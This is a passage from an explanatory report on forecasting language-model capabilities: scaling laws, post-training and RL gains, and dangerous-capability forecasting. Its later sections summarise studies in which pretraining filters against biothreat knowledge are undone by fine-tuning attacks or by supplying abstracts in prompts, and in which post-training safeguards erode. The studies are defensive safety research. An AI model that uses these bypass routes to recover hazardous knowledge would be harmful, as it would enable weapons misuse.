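The Apple team recommends resampling to add intervals to its forecasts. The published constants alone aren't enough to calculate an interval, because errors in A and α, or in B and β, tend to offset each other. Refitting to resampled runs preserves that relationship. It's better to resample whole runs than individual checkpoints, since checkpoints from the same run share much of their noise.

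To see how sensitive the limits are to error, suppose the ratio between the gain from data and the gain from parameters is uncertain by 20% either way, while the exponents are exact.

| | Limit from the published constants | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 billion | 17 to 44 billion |
| PIQA | 188 billion | 72 to 490 billion |

The range is wider for PIQA because β is smaller. The gain from data changes slowly as D grows, so the point where it equals the gain from parameters is hard to locate. With an error of this size, the model would still be too small for ARC-Easy, but the lower end of the PIQA range is almost equal to the 72.6 billion tokens the model had. An analyst with this result should report that data probably limit the PIQA score, but that the runs don't confirm this.

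If the interval is too wide, an analyst has to choose which model to train next to narrow it. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice for loss, using a grid of 30 small GPT-style models with five widths and six depths. A statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the loss curves of some models from those of the others, with a range of uncertainty. The team fitted a scaling law to many simulated sets of curves, which gave a distribution for the law's constants, and then chose further models to train to reduce the uncertainty. Their law predicts loss from compute alone, so an analyst would have to extend it to separate N and D before using it to find a data limit.

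### The held-out run

A law can predict a score accurately and still divide the error wrongly between model size and data, as the original Chinchilla fit did. A run that changes only the amount of data tests the data term separately. In the example, the analyst would refit the law without the 7.05-billion-parameter run on 136.9 billion tokens, then predict how much that run improves on the run of the same size on 72.6 billion. The published constants give an increase from 71.1% to 73.1% on ARC-Easy and from 78.0% to 79.4% on PIQA. These aren't real predictions, because the team used all the runs to fit the constants. The team released every run's scores, so anyone can repeat the fit without the 136.9-billion-token run.

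One such pair isn't conclusive. On PIQA, the gains from doubling N and doubling D differ by only 0.4 points, while the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of that error, but training runs still vary randomly. The analyst should therefore compare pairs at several model sizes and check whether the errors in the predicted gains average to zero. A matching set of pairs that differ only in N would test the other term.

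Changing only the data also requires some care with the training settings, because keeping them identical could handicap the longer run and make extra data look less useful than it is. The Apple team increased the batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step) in proportion to the square root of D, so the longer of these two runs would have had a batch about 37% larger.

### Detecting a real bend

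The task law above is smooth, but sometimes the slope of a measured curve really does change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation for such curves. With one break, it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is an error or score, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as the amount of data. The constant a is the value that y approaches at very large scale, and b sets the height of the curve. The break, a change from one power law to another, is at x = d₁. When x is well below d₁, the square bracket is close to 1, and the gap between y and a is proportional to x^(−c₀). The exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁) when x is well above d₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is, with smaller values making it sharper. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

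Unlike simple power laws, the broken law can reverse direction and can have an inflection point on linear axes. When Caballero and colleagues tested it on image classification with increasing amounts of pre-training data, it extrapolated best on 69% of tasks, compared with 14% for the best of four simpler equations. It also extrapolated best on 75% of language tasks.

In most of these tests, the points used for fitting were close to a single break, and the held-out points were further along the same curve. The results are good evidence that the equation can continue a bend that has begun to show, but not that it can predict one before there is any sign of it.

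The reason follows from the formula. On an illustrative curve with c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.2 and a break at 1 trillion tokens, doubling the data reduces the error above the floor by 19% before the break, but by only 7% well after it. If the largest run uses 100 billion tokens, a sharp break (f₁ = 0.2) changes the error at that point by less than one part in a million. A gradual break (f₁ = 1) changes it by about 2%, but a plain power law with a slightly different slope would fit almost as well. An analyst could not use the runs to locate the break in either case.

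For example, the Apple team fitted a one-break law to each of their twelve benchmarks, with compute as x. Their largest run used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, but all twelve fitted breaks are beyond that, at 4.6 × 10²² to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. HellaSwag, WebQS and GSM8K have very different questions, yet their breaks are at the same compute to five digits. This suggests that the fitting program's settings determined the location more than the scores did. The GSM8K curve also levels off at an accuracy of 152%. The broken law still predicted held-out models more accurately than the simple one on six of the twelve benchmarks, so a flexible curve can work over a short distance even when its constants have no physical meaning.

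To show that a bend is real and comes from the data, an analyst needs several runs on each side of it, all with the same model size N. A one-break law should then predict held-out runs better than a single power law with a floor. The single power law needs the floor because a curve that approaches a floor flattens on logarithmic axes even without a break. The analyst should also repeat the comparison at a second model size and with different random seeds.

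Some real bends in a scaling curve mark the start of measurable learning, not a shortage of data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves start flat, near their initial performance, and only gradually begin to follow a power law.

### Sub-scaling and redundant text

A curve can also flatten because new text repeats what the model has already learned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, studied "sub-scaling", in which performance improves more slowly than standard laws predict as models and datasets grow. From experiments on more than 400 models, they attribute it mainly to high data density, meaning a lot of redundant information in the dataset, and to a poor division of resources in training. They propose a modified scaling law that they say predicts performance better in such cases.

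Redundancy can slow improvement even when no two pages are identical. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens brings only about 6.3 times as much new information, so that effective data grows as D^0.8. A data exponent of 0.366 then becomes 0.293, and doubling the data reduces the data term by 18% instead of 22%. The model needs more varied text in this case, but someone looking only at the curve might conclude that it is too small to use more text. The procedure above can't distinguish these two problems either, because its "gain from doubling D" means doubling the supply of the same kind of text.

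To check for redundancy, a developer can train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on a random sample and one on a sample chosen for variety. If the model trained on the varied sample improves faster as the samples grow, redundancy is at least part of the problem. The developer should check that both samples are equally relevant to the test, since choosing for variety may also change the subject matter.

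The other cause in the study is how the developer divides compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D), not a property of the text. If most of a growing compute budget goes to more tokens for a small model, the ordinary Chinchilla equation already predicts slower improvement per unit of compute. A grid that varies N and D independently can distinguish this slowdown from one caused by redundancy, which a plot of score against compute can't do.

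### False signs of a data limit

Problems with the test or the training can stop a score from rising as models grow, which can look like a shortage of data. The same problems can also stop it from rising as the data grow, and the model may then seem to have reached its limit.

When a benchmark score is close to its maximum, changes in training barely affect it. In an appendix, the Apple team add a constant E to their compute-only law, so that the highest achievable score is e^(−E). For seven of the twelve benchmarks, the fitted maximum stayed at 100%. For PIQA it was 90.3% on the rescaled score, or about 95% accuracy, and adding E reduced the forecast error from 1.5 to 0.2 points. The fitted maximums for Winogrande and WebQS were 77.6% and 51%, which the team consider unlikely to be correct because the models were still far from a perfect score.

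This affects the earlier example, since the PIQA limit of 188 billion tokens comes from a law without a ceiling. With β at only 0.19, the data term shrinks so slowly that it can include error that no amount of data would remove. If we move the whole ceiling out of the data term and keep the same gain from data at 72.6 billion tokens, the limit falls to about 150 billion. The model would still be short of data, but by less. Refitting the N and D law with E included, as the team suggests, would properly test whether the limit moves.

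**Wrong answer keys.** If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, a model that knows every answer scores about 95%. The Apple team advise comparing the fitted maximum with the number of faulty or ambiguous questions. On PIQA, which has 1,838 questions, a fitted maximum of 95.4% implies that about 84 are faulty or ambiguous. Reviewers could start with questions where several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. If they find only a few faults, something else is flattening the curve, or the fitted maximum is wrong.

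**Poorly tuned training.** A model that overfits repeated text may only need different settings, such as stronger weight decay, even if it seems to need more text. To separate overfitting from an ordinary shortage of data, Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla equation to single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of the repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The gap between predicted and measured loss is the loss added by repetition. If this gap grows with the number of epochs, the developer should try stronger weight decay before looking for more text. For runs without repetition, the developer can retrain a few models from the corners of the grid with different learning rates and see whether the estimated limit moves.

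**Test questions in the training data.** A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The score may jump when a larger dataset includes pages containing the questions and answers, then flatten once the model has memorised them. It may also rise with model size because larger models memorise more. A developer can search the training text for long word sequences from the questions, remove the matching questions from the test and refit the scaling law. The search can miss paraphrases and translations, so a new set of questions is a stronger check. For programming, the Apple team used both HumanEval and LBPP, a test from a 2024 paper by Matton and colleagues on the leakage of code benchmarks. A jump on HumanEval alone would be a reason to look for leaks, though the tests' different difficulty could also explain it.

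**A task missing from the data.** The Apple team's C4 models, which stayed at chance on programming and mathematics at every size tested, need relevant data that more of the same text wouldn't provide. A developer can check for this problem by replacing a small part of the training text with relevant material while keeping N and D the same. The team's runs allow this kind of comparison because they include two 7.05-billion-parameter models, each trained on 136.9 billion tokens, one from C4 and the other from the main mix. The second model's data would include about 20 billion tokens of code and 14 billion of mathematics.

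### Adding data quality to the task law

The procedure estimates a limit for one dataset. Comparing datasets would require a law that relates model size, the amount of data, its quality and the task score. Chang and colleagues' formula relates all four by predicting average accuracy from model size and an effective amount of data, which accounts for quality. However, they didn't test it on new runs, and it can't show that two tasks have different limits because it predicts an average over eight benchmarks.

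An analyst could extend the Apple team's law by replacing D with q × D, where q is 1 for the reference dataset and a fitted constant for each of the others. They could estimate a separate q for each task, since text that is good for science questions may be useless for programming. The existing C4 runs aren't enough to estimate q because they all have about 20 tokens per parameter, so N and D rise together and a lower q would be hard to distinguish from a larger model-size term. The analyst would need C4 runs at several ratios of tokens to parameters, and would have to check whether α and β stay the same between datasets, which they did not in Ardalani and colleagues' experiments on loss.

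## Comparisons across released models, and the effect of post-training

Researchers outside a company can't train small versions of its next model, because they have neither its data nor its compute. They can instead test released models and look for an equation that links the scores to size, compute or other published details. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that open model families typically come in only three to five sizes, so researchers usually have to combine families.

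A serious weakness of combining released models in one analysis is that they usually differ in size, training text, release date and training recipe at once. If newer models use more compute and better text, a curve fitted to scores and compute will overestimate the effect of compute, because some of the gain came from the text.

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early study of this kind, used public models from several families to extrapolate benchmark scores from compute. Ruan and colleagues point out that he did this even though families may differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Their method tries to account for that difference.

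### A few shared abilities

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of a larger table. One combined score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

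Within a family, each combined score S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, and describe how efficiently each one turns compute into ability. The step from abilities to the score on a new task is the same for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + a)))

The weights w and the constant a are specific to the task. The team can also express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 4 × 10²² FLOP, its equivalent compute is 4 × 10²² FLOP.

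Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting most of their laws to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, which used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicting the performance of the other 30. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores. The three combined scores predicted the stronger models' performance with a much lower squared error than compute did, often from models scoring only slightly above chance.

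The team also published its fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. The equations were accurate on the new models, and because they were fixed in advance, the team could not have adjusted them to fit the results. There is less evidence on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The team predicted GPT-4's performance on two agent benchmarks from weaker models, but it held out only the top 10% of models, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

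All these tests used the stronger models' actual scores on the common benchmarks. They show that scores on common benchmarks can predict scores on harder ones, which is useful once a model exists. Before training, a forecaster would have to estimate S from compute, which requires θ and ν for the new family. Those two constants can be estimated only by testing smaller models in the family, so an outsider still depends on the developer to train and release those models.

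### Filling in a table of scores

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, predicted a model's missing task scores from the scores of similar models, much as online shops predict what a customer will like from the ratings of similar customers. Their table covered 72 models and 29 tasks, with 44% of the scores missing. The simplest version of the method gives each model and each task a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a model's list by a task's list item by item and adding up the products reproduces the known scores. The same calculation then estimates the missing ones.

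On a scale of 0 to 100, this version was off by 9.5 points on average. A neural network that also used published details, such as model size and the ability each task tests, was off by 7.9 points. These errors are large compared with those of the model ladder or the direct law, but the data are noisier. The team found that published scores for the same model on the same task often differ by up to 10 points, depending on the prompt's wording and the model's version.

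Their comparison with an ordinary scaling law is the most relevant to forecasting before training. For large models with no known scores, the scaling law had lower squared error than the collaborative method, although its predictions clustered around 50 on every task. The collaborative method did better once it had the new model's scores on two tasks, so its advantage, as with the shared abilities, depends on having a model to test.

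### Adding the data mix and design choices

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied how much of the difference in performance between models is left unexplained by model size and the number of training tokens. They described 92 base models, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, by their architecture and the mix of their training text. Many developers don't publish that mix, so the team also estimated it from the models' output. They prompted each model with only the marker that starts a document, generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and sorted these into web pages, code, books and other kinds. For models whose real mix was known, the share of web-like output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in training.

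For each benchmark, the team trained a predictor made of many small decision trees. They started with only N and D as features and added others as long as they reduced the error. The table gives average errors in percentage points on models left out of each fit. The first column of errors comes from always predicting the median score.

| Benchmark | Median score | N and D only | With other features | Reduction |
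|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features cut the error by 3% to 28% in relative terms. On the tests in the table, the reduction was 0.4 to 2.7 points. On MMLU, predicting from model size and token count had already removed 8.3 of the 12.3 points of error, and adding everything else the team recorded removed less than half a point more.

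The improvement was statistically significant on every benchmark, but the test compared 50 random ways of splitting the same 92 models. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but it is weaker evidence about models from other developers or later years. Decision trees also can't follow a trend beyond their data, such as to a model larger than any in the collection, because they build each prediction from the scores of models in their training data. Liu and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to interpolate, within about 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens.

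### What a correlation can establish about data quality

Of the features other than scale, the share of code mattered most. Models with more code in their training text did better on HumanEval and worse on language tests such as HellaSwag and Lambada. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance coding and language performance. Models whose output looked more like web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

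These patterns could arise without code or web text causing them. A developer that trains on a lot of code may be building a programming model and making many other choices to suit that goal. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a model trained on a larger share of code has a smaller share of something else. We can't tell from the comparison whether the code lowered the language scores or the missing books and web pages would have raised them. The share of code also doesn't measure effective data, since two datasets with 20% code can differ greatly in how clean or repetitive that code is.

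Developers are less likely to release a model that turned out badly, which distorts the comparison further. Liu and colleagues couldn't adjust for the unreleased models, but they did adjust for a related problem, the tendency of noisy results to look large. After that adjustment, architectural choices such as how a model encodes word order had only small effects, of about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

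The team says that causal claims need experiments, so it trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixes, changing only the share of code or web text. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15% to 25% was a reasonable compromise between language tasks and programming, as the comparison of released models had suggested. The experiments supported the web-text result less clearly, since the model with 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than the one with 30%. Each run stopped at 10 billion tokens on a learning-rate schedule meant for 100 billion, and most comparisons between runs used loss instead of accuracy.

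Although the small runs cover only one size, they are much better evidence about code than the 92 released models are. Comparing released models can show that N and D leave out something that matters, and suggest which mixes to test, but measuring the size of any effect requires controlled experiments like those on filtering and rewriting.

### The best scores reached at a given compute

Models also differ in their post-training, which can turn one base model into hundreds of versions with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high scores reach at each level of pre-training compute, rather than their average. It draws on about 5,000 results from public leaderboards and new tests of some 2,400 further models released up to March 2026.

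Their curve is meant to have 98% of models below it and 2% above. It has the familiar S-shape:

q(C) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that the curve lies near the top of the scores.

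The team avoided the highest score because it rises just from people submitting more models, and it may come from cheating or luck. One 1-billion-parameter model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

The table gives the estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/38 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The last two columns show whether the curve held for later models and how much post-training typically added to a base model's score.

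| Benchmark | What it tests | Score on the curve | Change over time | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Some, early on | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 54% | Rising | Large |
| BBH | Hard reasoning problems | 70% | Little | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions | 56% | Little | Small |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little | Small |
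| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little | Small |

The curve is better read as what the most successful recipes have achieved than as the level a developer can expect to reach with high probability, which is how Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe it. By definition, only 2% of the released models at a given compute score above it. The thousands of models also give less information about compute than one would expect from so many. For example, more than 600 of the leaderboard entries are versions of Llama 3 8B, and all of them are plotted at the same compute.

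### Where the curve has moved

To test whether the curves hold for later models, the team divided the leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three and counted how many models in the next period fell below it. On the four stable benchmarks, the share was within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a loose match, because the share above the curve could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, when the target was 2%. Over all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that does not depend on compute.

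Most of these tests looked only a few months ahead, and none went beyond the range of compute in the earlier period. The later models test the leaderboard curves over a longer period. Nearly all of them still scored below the curves on every benchmark except MATH Level 5, where some, mainly those with the most compute, scored well above the curve.

The same paper separately estimates how much mathematics scores have changed, by comparing the 98th-percentile score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the period its data covers.

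| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The rise on MMLU-Pro is estimated for a fixed number of parameters, so it can occur even though the benchmark's curve of scores against compute was stable. Developers have been training models of the same size on more and more text, so a recent 13-billion-parameter model may have been trained with many times the compute of an early one.

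More training text can't explain all of the change in mathematics. A 13-billion-parameter model would need about 13 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that compute, the leaderboard curve predicts 54% on MATH Level 5, far below the 94% estimated for the latest models of that size. On MMLU-Pro, the two estimates are close, at 56% and 52%. Anyone who used the mathematics curve to plan a new model in 2026 would have expected far too low a score.

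Test questions leaking into training data could explain part of a rise like this. The team looked for leakage in a different mathematics test, AIME 2025. They checked whether models released after its questions were published scored higher on it than their results on an older test would predict. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but could easily have been due to chance, so modest leakage remains possible.

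### Why a base-model forecast can miss the released system

The curve moved on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks where post-training raises scores most. Post-training methods have changed quickly, and a better method can raise a base model's scores without changing its N, D or pre-training loss. A forecast for the base model would be a fair guide to the released model's score on MMLU-Pro, where base models were already close to the curve, but it could be far too low on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

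The ladder, FLP and direct-law experiments all forecast the scores of base models, before any post-training, with errors of a few points. To forecast the score of the post-trained model it will release, a developer also has to predict the gain from post-training, which adds further uncertainty.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that among the largest commercial models, GPQA scores still rose clearly with pre-training compute. But scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, a competition for American high-school students, showed no such pattern.

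Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. GPT-5 was still stronger on most reasoning and programming tests, so a forecast based on compute alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The models also differed in their data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show that compute had stopped helping.

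### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) testing whether the gains are predictable. They fitted this curve:

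R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, and C here is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. If B is 2, a run has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

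For a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the forecast. The ceilings from three repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02, or 2 points of pass rate, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be due to chance.

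The extrapolations cover only a factor of two to three, far less than the model ladder's extrapolations do. They also become easier late in a run. With B at 2, going from four to eight times C_mid adds less than 5% of the total gain, so a forecast over that range would look accurate even if the fitted curve were somewhat wrong. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

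The curve is most useful for choosing between recipes, because a developer who compares them after a short run without fitting a curve could easily pick the worse one. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but led to a higher final pass rate. Larger batches had the same effect. In one early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

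An accurate forecast of the pass rate on held-out problems doesn't necessarily predict benchmark scores, because those problems come from the same collection as the training problems. In the main runs, scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily. But with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on outside benchmarks stall while the held-out pass rate kept improving.

These forecasts are made after reinforcement learning has started, when the base model already exists. The ceiling also depends on that model. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and the smaller model's curve could not have predicted the margin. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that combine pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data to future work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how best to spend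 the compute used to sample answers. Without a combined law, a developer can forecast the base model's performance from small runs before training, but has to wait for the early part of the reinforcement-learning run to forecast the final performance.

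## Forecasting dangerous capabilities before training

Some of the abilities that developers and governments most want to forecast could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These abilities are also among the hardest to forecast from small models, which usually score no better than chance on the relevant tests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical questions as a harmless substitute, but their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were still too weak for the scores to be informative. Loss on medical text was informative at every model size, though a low loss on a subject doesn't show that a model can carry out a long practical task in it.

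Good tests are also scarce and expensive. A common one is WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite a cost of over $200,000 for making its questions and datasets. They also found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology part, and that three language models all correctly answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions when shown only the answer choices. A forecast of the biology score therefore partly predicts how well a model takes tests.

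An average score can also miss rare successes. A model that gives a usable answer to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on a small test, but someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer.

### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer may be able to limit a dangerous ability by removing the text a model would learn it from. Experiments that filter training data in this way test whether doing so limits that ability while others keep improving as N and D grow.

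O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, most of them technical terms from virology and related fields. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pre-training. A less strict version used the same filter for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

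| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 868 that the three models couldn't all guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Since guessing scores 25%, both filters removed about half of the model's margin over chance on the 868 questions. The difference between the filters is too small to mean much, because a score near 35% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When the team scored each answer separately, without listing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, so their remaining multiple-choice margin may come partly from comparing the options.

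Ordinary abilities barely changed. With the gentler filter, MMLU accuracy fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, while scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and Lambada rose slightly. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with equal numbers of examples. Filtering reduced WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over chance. They saw no significant drop on MMLU, prose or code. They describe the model only as medium-sized, so the result can't be used as a point on a scaling curve.

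The Anthropic experiments also show why a developer can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts sample documents. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the team's most accurate classifier on synthetic examples. But when the team added it as a second step after their usual classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without a filter. This was probably because the synthetic examples differed too much from real web pages.

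Commercial models add little public evidence. OpenAI states in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pre-training data, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that companies avoid revealing pre-training details because of competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders can't measure the effect of such a filter without a matching unfiltered model.

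### Whether filtering works better on larger models

O'Brien and colleagues tested one model size and left scaling trends for filtering to future work. Rathi and Radford measured such a trend, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

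They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. In the token version, a classifier marks the medical words in each document, a placeholder replaces them, and the model is not trained to predict them. The rest of the document stays in the training data. At 521 million parameters, this method raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, while raising the loss on biology less.

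Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows as the square of the parameter count. The model trained with document filtering therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal does about as well as one with 21 million.

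The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the slowdown for document filtering, which is within the measured range. The largest model in the series used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. If the unfiltered series also began at 61 million parameters, estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown requires extrapolating its loss curve well below the smallest model.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the scaling exponent for medical text was smaller after filtering. A filtered model's medical ability can still improve with scale, but it falls further behind that of an unfiltered model of the same size. A developer therefore has to fit a new curve to small models trained with the same filter, as with the general quality filters that Ardalani and colleagues tested.

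The largest models' task scores agree with the losses. After filtering, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did much worse at answering common health questions in their own words. In their text, Rathi and Radford describe the health answers after token filtering as 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, but in a figure caption they give up to 20 times. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

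They warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few random errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, but it also removed more useful text. Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons development, so the size of the slowdown may not carry over to more dangerous subjects.

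### How the information can return

A model can later learn material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models whose safeguards came only from post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

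But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the text used in pre-training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Anyone able to run such an attack could also run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text than getting enough computing power, though they did not test how much text an attack needs or how good that text must be.

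Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. The initial effect of filtering grew with model size, but larger models needed less fine-tuning to undo it as a share of their pre-training compute.

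A user can also supply the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could provide the same information. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

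This limits what a forecast for a filtered base model can establish. A low predicted score on WMDP means the model will have little built-in knowledge of the subject. If the released system will have web search, the forecaster also has to predict how well the model can use the documents it finds. That ability probably grows with general reading and reasoning skills, which the filter leaves intact.

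O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which it would learn from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They compared their results with earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

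Many dangerous tasks involve more than answering questions about a subject. An agent that attacks a computer network has to run commands, read the results and recover from mistakes. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on three tests of this kind of multi-step work. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to repair, Cybench covers cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench covers research engineering in machine learning.

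Most companies no longer publish the training compute of their best models, so the team used the release date instead. They first predicted a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo + b)))

They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all the models they had, assuming that models with the same rating get the same benchmark score.

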